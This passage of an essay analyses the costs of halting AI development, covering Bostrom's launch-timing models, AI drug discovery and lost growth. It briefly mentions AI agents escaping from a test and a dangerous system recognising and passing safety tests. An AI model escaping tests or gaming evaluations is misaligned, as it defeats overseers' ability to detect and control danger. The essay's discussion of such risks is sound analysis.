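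The true death toll of a halt is lower than the ceiling, because it includes only the people AI would have saved. A roofer who falls off a ladder in 2028 would probably have died with or without superintelligence. The toll isn't much lower if AI's benefits take years to arrive. Suppose an AI launched in 2030 would prevent no deaths for five years, while trials and factories caught up, and half of all deaths from 2035. Launching it in 2031 moves the whole schedule back a year, so the improvement starts in 2036 and about 31 million more people die in 2035. The number of deaths a delay causes therefore depends mainly on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent.

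The table compares these deaths with the risk that AI kills all eight billion people now alive. One percentage point of that risk equals 80 million expected deaths.

| Length of halt | Deaths if AI would have prevented all of them | Cut in risk that saves as many lives | Deaths if AI would have prevented a quarter | Cut in risk that saves as many lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 points | 16 million | 0.2 points |
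| 5 years | 310 million | 3.9 points | 78 million | 1.0 point |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 points | 155 million | 1.9 points |

With the ceiling, a ten-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 7.8 points, rather than the 12.5 that Barnett's figure implied. If causing a death is five times as bad as failing to prevent one, a cut of about 1.6 points is enough. His two verdicts still hold if AI would prevent most deaths. The one-year delay he would welcome saves 800 million lives on average and loses at most 62 million, while the ten-year delay he would refuse saves 80 million and loses up to 620 million. But if AI would prevent fewer than about one death in eight, even the ten-year delay saves more lives than it loses.

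Years of life lost are a better measure than deaths, because a count of deaths gives the same weight to a man of 85 who misses a drug that would have given him two more years and to a child killed by AI. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person who dies during the halt loses those 20 years, but a person killed by AI also loses the 40 or so years that the average person would have had left without it. Each death from AI then counts three times as much as a death during the halt, and a ten-year halt breaks even at 2.6 points instead of 7.8.

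### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's 2026 models count years of life. The simplest one compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without AI. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

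If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

So even a 90% chance of immediate death would be a good bet for someone who cared only about the average number of years ahead. This is because the prize is 35 times the life at stake. If AI gave people only 20 more years, leaving them 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk of death would fall to one in three.

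Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk "acceptable". The model shows only the level of risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy, and it leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### The best time to launch

In the next model the world can wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom works out the waiting time, t*, that gives people now alive the most years on average:

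t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example from 20% to 18% and then to 16.2%, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m₀ is a person's annual chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the annual chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
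- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. An initial risk of 5% gives 0.05 × 5.37 = 0.27, which is below 1, so the world should launch at once. A risk of 20% gives 1.07. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. A risk of 50% gives 2.68 and a wait of 9.4 years.

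Both waits end when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that level, another year of safety work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but people would also run about a 2% risk of dying during that year when they could have survived a launch. Waiting gains more than it loses only until that point. With an initial risk of 50%, launching at once gives people 700 more years on average, and waiting raises this to about 910.

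Some of the results for other rates of safety progress are below.

| Annual fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done and the launch can come fairly early. A reader who reprogrammed the model reproduced these results but found a misprint elsewhere in the table, where the best wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

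### How many die while waiting

In the model, 21% of the people alive today, or about 1.7 billion, die during the 9.4-year wait. That estimate is much too high, because at 62 million deaths a year the total would be about 580 million, or 7%.

The discrepancy comes from m₀. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, regardless of age. At that rate, 200 million people would die every year, more than three times his own count. Most people die old, and only about 0.8% of the world's population dies in a year. A constant rate is adequate for choosing between now and never, because only total life expectancy matters for that choice, but whether to wait another year depends on how many people will die in that year.

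With an annual death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5%, launching becomes the best choice once the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 18.6%. The best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years for an initial risk of 20%, and from 9 years to about 20 for a risk of 50%. Those waits are a little too long, since people alive today would die at a faster rate as they aged. If their death rate had reached 1% a year by the time of the launch, the wait for a 20% risk would be nearer nine years, still far longer than eight months. At an initial risk of 5%, launching at once remains best.

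Bostrom could defend the 2.5% rate by adding other dangers to ordinary deaths, and in reply to a reader he mentioned nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of order. But these dangers would have to raise the average person's yearly chance of dying by 1.7 percentage points to close the gap, and he doesn't argue for anything so high. His later models start from the same rate, so the waits they produce are probably too short as well.

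The deaths during a wait still matter. At a 50% risk, launching at once would kill four billion people on average. Under the original plan, the world would wait 9.4 years. About 580 million people would die in the meantime, and an 18.6% risk to the remaining 7.4 billion would add 1.4 billion deaths on average. Waiting halves the average toll, but the 580 million deaths are certain, while the 1.4 billion is an average over possible outcomes.

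### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Because the longer life is now worth less than twice the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best wait before launching. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years for an initial risk of 20% and 11.3 years for 50%.

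AI might make life better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were twice as good, the best wait at a 50% risk would shrink to 6.7 years, and at a 20% risk it would be best to launch now. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, with these numbers an immediate launch would be best only for a risk below about 34%, because at higher risks hurrying is too likely to lose that future altogether. A large enough gain in quality also reverses the effect of impatience, since an impatient person wants the good years to start soon.

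Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, even with $10,000 added. Bostrom models this caution by valuing each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, at a rate typical of studies in health economics. The best wait is then 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20% and 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50%, and the risk at launch is roughly 18% to 21%. This much caution changes the results little. But those studies presumably dealt with lifespans people could imagine, and no one knows how much someone would value their thirteenth century of life.

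### Why pause late

These models assume that safety improves at the same pace every year. Bostrom's later models add a burst of progress, or "safety windfall", that he expects once researchers have a finished AGI to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% for five years and 2% after that.

At those rates, a 20% risk drops to about 10.5% in the first 16 months, but only to about 8% over the next five years. The best pause is therefore short. If AGI existed today, it would last about four months for an initial risk of 5% and 16 months for a risk of 20% or 50%. Up to 80 million people would die during a 16-month pause.

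The burst is also a reason to reach AGI quickly before pausing, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If the world could speed up development at will, the best plan in the model would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

The advice depends on the assumed burst, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out an important danger, that the AI could cause a catastrophe while researchers are still studying it, before anyone launches it. Bostrom does consider a world that grows more dangerous once AGI is near. If the death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause for a 20% risk falls from 16 months to between six and seven. Shortening the pause makes sense if the added danger comes from bioweapons or war, but if it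 comes from the paused system itself, it would be wiser to pause before building that system than to launch it sooner.

Testing can improve on any date fixed in advance. In the most elaborate model, the developers don't know how dangerous their finished system is. They start with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, and test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. With the burst of progress, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%.

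Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario they delay the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they bring the launch forward by two years at a slightly higher risk. People do better on average in both scenarios. But a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five, and one that could recognise a test might pass them all. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

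### Wealth, long life and the survival of the species

Longer lives can justify much more extinction risk than greater prosperity can. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The right length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces ordinary deaths, the planner should tolerate far more risk in total.

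Suppose someone values a year of life at six times a year's income, so that a year at today's income scores 6. Suppose also that AI would make this person ten times richer.

- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the richer year scores 6 + ln(10) = 8.3. The person should accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%.
- If extra income loses its value faster, the score might be 7 − 1/c, where c is income as a multiple of today's. The richer year scores 6.9 and the limit is 13%. Infinite wealth would raise it only to 14%.
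- If AI doubled the person's remaining years and left income unchanged, the limit would be 50%.

Defenders of the cost-of-delay argument can therefore justify much more risk by promising cures than by promising prosperity. Jones argued in 2016 that growing richer may itself be a reason for caution, because extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life keep their value. Bostrom also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in a 2020 paper that faster growth could instead make the world safer in the long run by making it rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

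In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed humanity's risk from launching AGI against its risk from waiting. In the model, humanity should wait as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by more than other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Selfish people should accept more risk, because they could also die of old age while waiting. Binder worried that better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the risk of extinction, because they could tempt selfish developers to launch.

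### Objections to the models

Bostrom said he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that launching can raise life expectancy even when the risk is high. A much larger figure would hardly change the best time to launch. With the risk falling by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches 18.6%, and that threshold would rise to only about 19% even if people never died. But if people lived only another 100 years after the launch, it would be better to wait until the risk fell to 11.5%. The models assume an answer to the medical question of whether AI could extend life even that far, and how soon.

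Bostrom's figures also leave out outcomes worse than death. One reader feared that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the lives after a failed launch were as bad as those after a successful one would be good, and just as long, the highest tolerable risk of failure would fall from 97% to just under 49%. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable risk of losing control could be higher than his figures, which are for extinction.

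Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to stop ageing without superintelligence, although by his own account this could justify a much longer wait. In one version, where people stop ageing before the launch and discount the future by only 1.5% a year, the best pause for a 50% risk is almost 15 years. Bostrom's reply gave no probability. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that technical progress had been slow. If AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, he saw that as one more reason to pause late.

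The models leave out people's other wishes. To test how much this matters, the reader who found the misprint supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to overturn the advice to hurry. A tenth of 1,120 years is easier to give up than a tenth of 40, but the calculation doesn't show whether people would actually do it.

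Bostrom answered this kind of criticism by saying that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complex morality, but a part that philosophers can usefully study by itself. That approach is reasonable, but his waiting times can't serve as a recommendation until somebody adds the other parts. He says himself that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

The harshest objection combines the simplest model with the footnote about the share of humanity that dies. Together they imply that a 97% chance of killing everyone is about as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. A reader called the second deal horrible and the first worse, because the second at least leaves some people alive to have descendants. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology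 advance, even if the results are the same. He also said that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

Both replies are fair, but the first limits how much his models bear on the dispute over consent. If it matters how a death comes about, adding up years of life isn't enough to compare building with halting, because a year lost to a launch may count for more than a year lost to a delay, and the formula has no term for that difference.

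A model based on the interests of whoever is alive at the time would not lead to endless delay, as long as the risk keeps falling. One reader wondered whether it would justify a new three-year delay every year. But each year brings the risk closer to the level at which launching is best, so after one year a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait.

### How fast the risk falls

Of the models' assumptions, the rate of safety progress matters most. If waiting doesn't make AI safer, the best choice in the simple timing model is either to launch now or never to launch, and launching now is better at any risk below 97%. The table shows how fast the risk has to fall for some delay to be better than launching now, first with the actual death rate and then with the higher one in the models. The figures cover only people now alive and assume that a successful launch gives them 1,400 more years.

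| Risk of a launch today | Annual fall needed if 0.8% of people die each year | Annual fall needed if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 25% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Aaronson's personal limit of 2% looks very strict beside Bostrom's 97%. A 2% limit would make sense for someone who cared only about people now alive if the risk were falling by about 29% a year, and it could make sense at a slower rate for someone who cares about future generations. At a risk of 25%, the figure Amodei gives for AI going really badly, a delay becomes worthwhile if the risk falls by only about 2% in a year, from 25% to 24.5%.

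Nobody knows how quickly a delay would reduce the risk from AI. If the five-year pause that Scher and colleagues consider halved the risk, that would be a fall of about 13% a year. But if Barnett is right that AI becomes safer mainly through use, a halt could slow safety progress as well as medicine, and people would die during the halt without the expected improvement in safety.

How fast the risk falls also depends on what people do during the halt. In the timing model, if the initial risk is 50%, increasing the annual fall in risk from 10% to 50% shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9. At today's death rate, about 340 million people die in the five and a half years between those two waits. If more money and researchers could achieve even part of that improvement, a government that imposed a halt without paying for safety research would be making patients wait longer than necessary.

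## How much medicine and growth a halt would hold back

The timing models rest on the assumption that advanced AI would prevent a large share of deaths. If it made medical research ten times as fast, a one-year halt would leave patients nine years of ordinary research behind, because researchers would make one year's progress instead of ten. If it made research only 10% faster, the same halt would leave them about five weeks behind. The factual dispute is about where the speed-up would fall between these extremes, and how much of it would continue during a halt.

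### A century in a decade

The tenfold figure comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies. His central forecast, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), was that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, so he thought it might double again, to 150.

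Amodei argued that a few discoveries account for most of the progress in biology, and that the same people often make several of them. This suggests to him that discovery depends more on scarce talent than on luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Millions of excellent researchers might have realised this sooner.

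He did not expect a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. He also expected clinical trials to slow progress, though less than they do now. Trials are long partly because most drugs have small effects that are hard to detect, and the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, got through theirs in under a year.

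His later statements have varied in tone. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that better drugs might cut trials to one year. In August 2026 he called the promise to cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and admitted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, according to the news site Transformer. Three months later, in a video for people thinking of buying Anthropic's shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years was impossible, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?*

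Amodei had shares to sell, but he had made a similar forecast two years earlier. The bigger change is that in the video he counted the decade from today, rather than from the arrival of very powerful AI, as he had in 2024.

### From target to patient

Most new drugs start with a *target*, a molecule in the body that scientists think drives a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, test it in cells and animals, and then in people in three phases. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites an estimate that the whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Amodei puts the part that regulators oversee at seven to eight years, leaving up to about seven for the earlier work.

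The Phase 3 pass rate below comes from the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials (Teslo, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*). The other trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI speeds up or improves so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Up to about 7 years for this and the next two steps | Often unclear until Phase 2 | A little |
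| Designing a compound | | Very few compounds become drugs | A lot |
| Tests in cells and animals | | | Some predictions of side effects |
| Phase 1: is it safe? (20–100 people) | Several months | 70% | AI-designed drugs seem to pass more often |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? (up to several hundred) | Several months to 2 years | 33% | No clear gain |
| Phase 3: is it better than the alternative? (300–3,000) | 1 to 4 years | 58% | Paperwork and choice of trial sites |
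| Regulator's review | About a year | Most | Paperwork |

The FDA's pass rate for Phase 3 is lower than Teslo's, at 25% to 30%, but at that rate only about 6% of drugs that enter trials would get through all the phases. Teslo's rate implies 13%, which is closer to the one in ten that she and others quote for the whole process.

AI has so far helped most with finding compounds that act on a biological target, which was no longer the main obstacle to new drugs. Databases list more than a million such compounds, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). In a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Shaywitz and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage. Better odds of success in trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. Of 100 drugs entering trials, about 70 pass Phase 1, 23 pass Phase 2 and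 13 pass Phase 3. If AI doubled the pass rate in Phase 2, 27 would pass all three, even if trials took just as long.

Drugs fail in Phase 2 mostly because they don't help patients enough, and often because scientists chose the wrong target. Shaywitz quotes Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who runs a drug company, as saying the industry is getting good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug projects under way in 2024 aimed at just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs in development.

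Teslo objects that Amodei's idea of a one-year trial confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. One kind of rat experiment predicts so well which osteoporosis drugs will work that 84% of the drugs pass Phase 3. Yet only two are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so to show that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Even if AI made every drug as likely to succeed, companies might still not pay to test the ones for diseases that progress slowly.

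Amodei is right that stronger drugs need smaller trials. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. That saves money and speeds up recruitment, but measuring five-year survival still takes five years. Researchers could avoid the wait by using a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign such as bone density that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. But proving that a sign is reliable also takes long trials, and researchers spent 12 years getting regulators to accept bone density.

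### What AI has done for patients so far

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Investors had put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). AI enthusiasts had argued that September that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines, and Primack and Rychlewski replied that rhetoric was "no substitute for results".

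The best results come from two drugs. Rentosertib treats a disease that scars the lungs. IntuitionLabs reports that after 12 weeks in a Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Zasocitinib, for the skin disease psoriasis, beat an approved rival in a Phase 3 trial in June 2026, and the FDA should decide on it early in 2027. But its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations and started from a target that others had already validated, so whether AI "discovered" it depends on how the word is defined.

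Some drugs found with AI have also failed. One, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early trial. Bilodeau notes that AI-designed drugs do better than others in Phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. One would expect this if AI has become good at making safe, well-behaved compounds without a much better understanding of disease.

The protein designs that OpenAI announced in November 2026 fit that pattern. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models did work usually done by specialised biology models, designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound, with signs of binding across five targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound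 to targets* (2026). But binding is a very early stage in the table above, and most compounds that bind never become drugs.

AI is already helping patients more directly in breast cancer screening. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that turned up between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial doesn't show how many lives this saves, since some of the extra cancers found might never have been fatal. Still, the trial is much better evidence than any forecast, and the software it tested was built for a single job.

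### Proofs and patients

AI advanced much faster in mathematics over the same period. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

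An AI that works on proofs can find out at once whether a step is valid and try again thousands of times an hour. Koller makes the same point about software, where a compiler catches many errors immediately. For a dementia drug, the equivalent check is whether patients decline more slowly, and more computing can't make dementia progress faster. An AI can still learn from quicker tests on cells or mice, but it may then learn to find treatments that work in mice and not in people.

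Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that cures will follow at the same pace. Even AlphaFold succeeded under conditions that were unusually good for biology. Researchers had spent decades measuring protein shapes in a standard form, and they could check new predictions against further measurements. Transformer points out that nothing comparable exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Old laboratory records are messy, and measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so scientists can't watch the same cell change.

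Emilia Javorsky, a physician, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back a cure more than a lack of intelligence does. She works for the institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so her conclusion suits her employer as much as Amodei's suits his. But Koller and Shaywitz, who both expect AI to help medicine greatly, describe much the same obstacles.

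Believers in superintelligence reply that it would design better experiments, need fewer of them and use robots to run them day and night. Some of that seems likely. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on ageing, told Transformer that AI combined with better hardware could make automated laboratories more realistic, but that nobody can yet build anything like the human hand. He gave primate lifespan as an example of something researchers cannot practically measure at scale, and robots cannot speed up that measurement.

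Catastrophes may therefore come sooner than cures. Barnett is right that both would require an extremely capable AI. But testing a cure can mean recruiting 10,000 patients and following them for five years, while an AI could break into the world's computer networks without any such trial. It is consistent to believe that superintelligence could be dangerous within months of its launch and that most of its medical benefits would take a decade.

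### What would keep running

Some halts would stop far more medicine than others. The table covers three simple versions.

| Halt | Existing medical AI | New specialised medical AI | Today's general models | More capable general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No larger general models | Continues | Continues | Continue | Stop |
| No new models of any kind | Continues, but nobody can retrain it | Stops | Continue | Stop |
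| No deployment of new models | Continues | Stays in the laboratory | Continue | Stay inside the companies |

Swedish women would keep their AI-assisted screening under all three kinds of halt. But under a ban on all new models, engineers could not retrain the software when hospitals bought new scanners, so it would slowly become less useful.

The ban on deployment looks bad for both sides, because patients would get nothing from new models while companies could go on building the systems that people fear. OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July by escaping from a test, before anyone had sold them as a product.

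A halt limited to larger general models would hold back medicine the least, but legislators would have to define carefully which models it covers. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, just over the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Scientists could therefore build its successor only if officials accepted it as safe, single-purpose AI. The proposed ban on research into better algorithms could also slow medical software, which is often built with methods invented for chatbots.

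Hospitals, regulators and drug companies could also do a lot during any of these halts. Amodei wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and for using smaller control groups in trials. Without such reforms, he writes, AI "will simply jam or overload this system". Teslo wants early trials to start sooner, as they do in Australia, where ethics committees review most of them and researchers only notify the regulator. These changes don't require a more powerful model, and neither does collecting better data on human disease, which Koller thinks AI lacks most.

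### Who would miss the cures

Drugs spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, so most of those that will reach patients before about 2033 are already in it. AI could improve how companies test these drugs, but it is too late to redesign them. A halt that began now would therefore mostly hold back treatments for the mid-2030s and later.

This means the cost-of-delay argument is mostly about people who are healthy today and don't know that a halt would lead to their deaths. A woman with two years to live is the most sympathetic example a critic of a halt can give, but even an AI launched next month probably wouldn't cure her. The deaths of people who are now healthy count just as much as hers. But governments can ask healthy people in advance what delay they would accept, and a law passed years before they fall ill might well be in their interest when it passes.

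Some treatments found by AI could reach a dying patient quickly. An AI might find that an existing medicine works for her disease, and her doctor could prescribe it the same week. Today's models can already look for such uses, and only some halts would prevent better models from being used for this. A superintelligence might also produce a treatment so obviously effective that regulators let dying patients have it at once. Someone who expects that can still oppose a halt on her behalf.

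The main argument that existing AI is enough for now is that medicine has made little use of it. The Swedish trial's full results are less than a year old, and most of the world's hospitals have not yet adopted anything similar. Transformer concludes that today's AI "can and should be put to work", and that it would make a great difference wherever good data exist.

The reply is that specialised models can deliver only the small gains. Bostrom expects superintelligence to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's destroys and restore old people to youthful health, and no one expects a better mammogram reader to do either. Barnett would make the same argument about building the factories that new treatments need. OpenAI's protein designs support this argument slightly, because they show general models doing work that specialised ones usually do.

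Suppose existing and specialised AI alone would double the pace of medical research. If more advanced AI would raise it to ten times the ordinary pace, a one-year halt that spared existing and specialised tools would hold back eight years of ordinary progress, compared with nine if it stopped them too. If more advanced AI would only triple the pace, sparing those tools would cut the loss from two years to one. The more that advanced AI would speed up research, the smaller the share of the loss that an exemption would prevent. AI's thin record in the clinic doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up, because the systems that are supposed to produce it don't exist yet, but it gives little reason to assume one.

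### Lost income and deaths

A halt could also kill people by making them poorer, since people with more money tend to buy safer cars, eat better and see doctors sooner. The economists James Broughel and Kip Viscusi have estimated how many deaths a given loss of income causes. They start from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 workers accepts $1,100 less pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they give up $11 million to prevent one death. If people spend about ten cents of each extra dollar on safety, a group has to lose about $110 million before its safety spending falls by $11 million and one more person dies. Broughel and Viscusi's own estimate is about $109 million per death.

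Suppose a halt leaves the American economy, worth roughly $30 trillion a year, 1% smaller than it would have been.

1. The loss is 0.01 × $30 trillion = $300 billion a year.
2. Dividing by $109 million gives about 2,750 extra deaths a year.
3. About three million Americans die every year, so this is an increase of roughly 0.1%.

If the halt took a percentage point off growth every year for a decade, income would be about 1% lower than otherwise in the first year, 2% lower in the second, and so on. The total loss would be about 55% of a year's income, or $16.5 trillion, and about 150,000 people would die as a result. That is a lot of people, but it would add about 0.5% to the roughly 30 million American deaths that will occur in those ten years anyway.

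These numbers are rough. Sunstein reported older estimates as low as $7 million in losses per death, and at that rate a $300 billion loss would lead to 43,000 deaths a year. Illness also makes people poor, which can make poverty look deadlier than it is. In the short run, the link can reverse. The economist Christopher Ruhm showed in 2000 that American death rates fell as unemployment rose.

The number of deaths also depends on who loses the money. If most of the lost income would have gone to shareholders in AI companies, few people would skip a visit to the doctor because of a halt. If it would have gone to farmers in Malawi, the same loss could cause far more deaths, because poor people give up much more safety for each dollar they lose. The method also works only for small changes, since it assumes that the next dollar buys as much safety as the last, so it is unsuitable for an economy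 that AI would have made ten times richer. Adding these deaths to those from delayed cures also risks counting the same person twice.

### How much growth is at stake

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American output over ten years. Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023 that it would raise world output by 7% over a decade. Also in 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later founded Mechanize with Barnett, reviewed the case for growth ten times as fast as today's. They judged it plausible if AI could do nearly all the work people do, but thought no one should be confident of it. In his 2024 essay, as excerpted on AI for Less Suffering, Amodei described a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in developing countries, half of it from AI helping to run their economies better.

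These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of AI. Acemoglu considered the tasks that AI at the time could take over or help with, while Erdil and Besiroglu considered AI that could replace workers in general. A halt that left today's models running would give up little of Acemoglu's 1% and nearly all of the explosive growth. The growth at stake, like the medicine, therefore depends mostly on systems that don't exist yet.

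The claim that a halt would cause deaths depends mainly on delayed cures. If AI would have brought modest growth, the lost income would cause few deaths compared with the number that critics of a halt expect from those delays. If growth would have been explosive, people would lose a great deal, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many deaths that loss would cause.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

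The most useful measure would be the Phase 2 success rate, which is about a third for all drugs. If AI-designed drugs really passed half the time, researchers would need results from about 60 of them to be reasonably sure the improvement wasn't luck. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed drugs in human trials in early 2026, so the answer could come within a few years. Researchers would have to agree in advance which drugs count as AI-designed, since otherwise companies will apply the label only to their successes. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib will get more attention, but a single drug of disputed origin is weak evidence.

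Researchers could find out whether medicine needs larger general models by giving the same problems to a specialised system, a 2026 general model and each new general model, then testing the answers in the laboratory without knowing which system gave them. Phase 2 results won't show this. The problems should include choosing targets, the source of most drug failures, as well as designing compounds. If newer general models kept choosing better targets, a halt would hold back more medicine than sceptics think. If all the systems did about equally well because they lacked the same data, a halt on larger models would hold back little, and money for measuring human disease would help patients more than another training run.

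## Golden Rice and stem cell research

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how many people would die because of an AI halt. But critics have also blamed earlier restrictions on technology for deaths, and enough time has passed to test some of their claims. Campaigners and courts delayed Golden Rice, which was meant to prevent blindness in poor children, and President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells.

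### A rice with vitamin A

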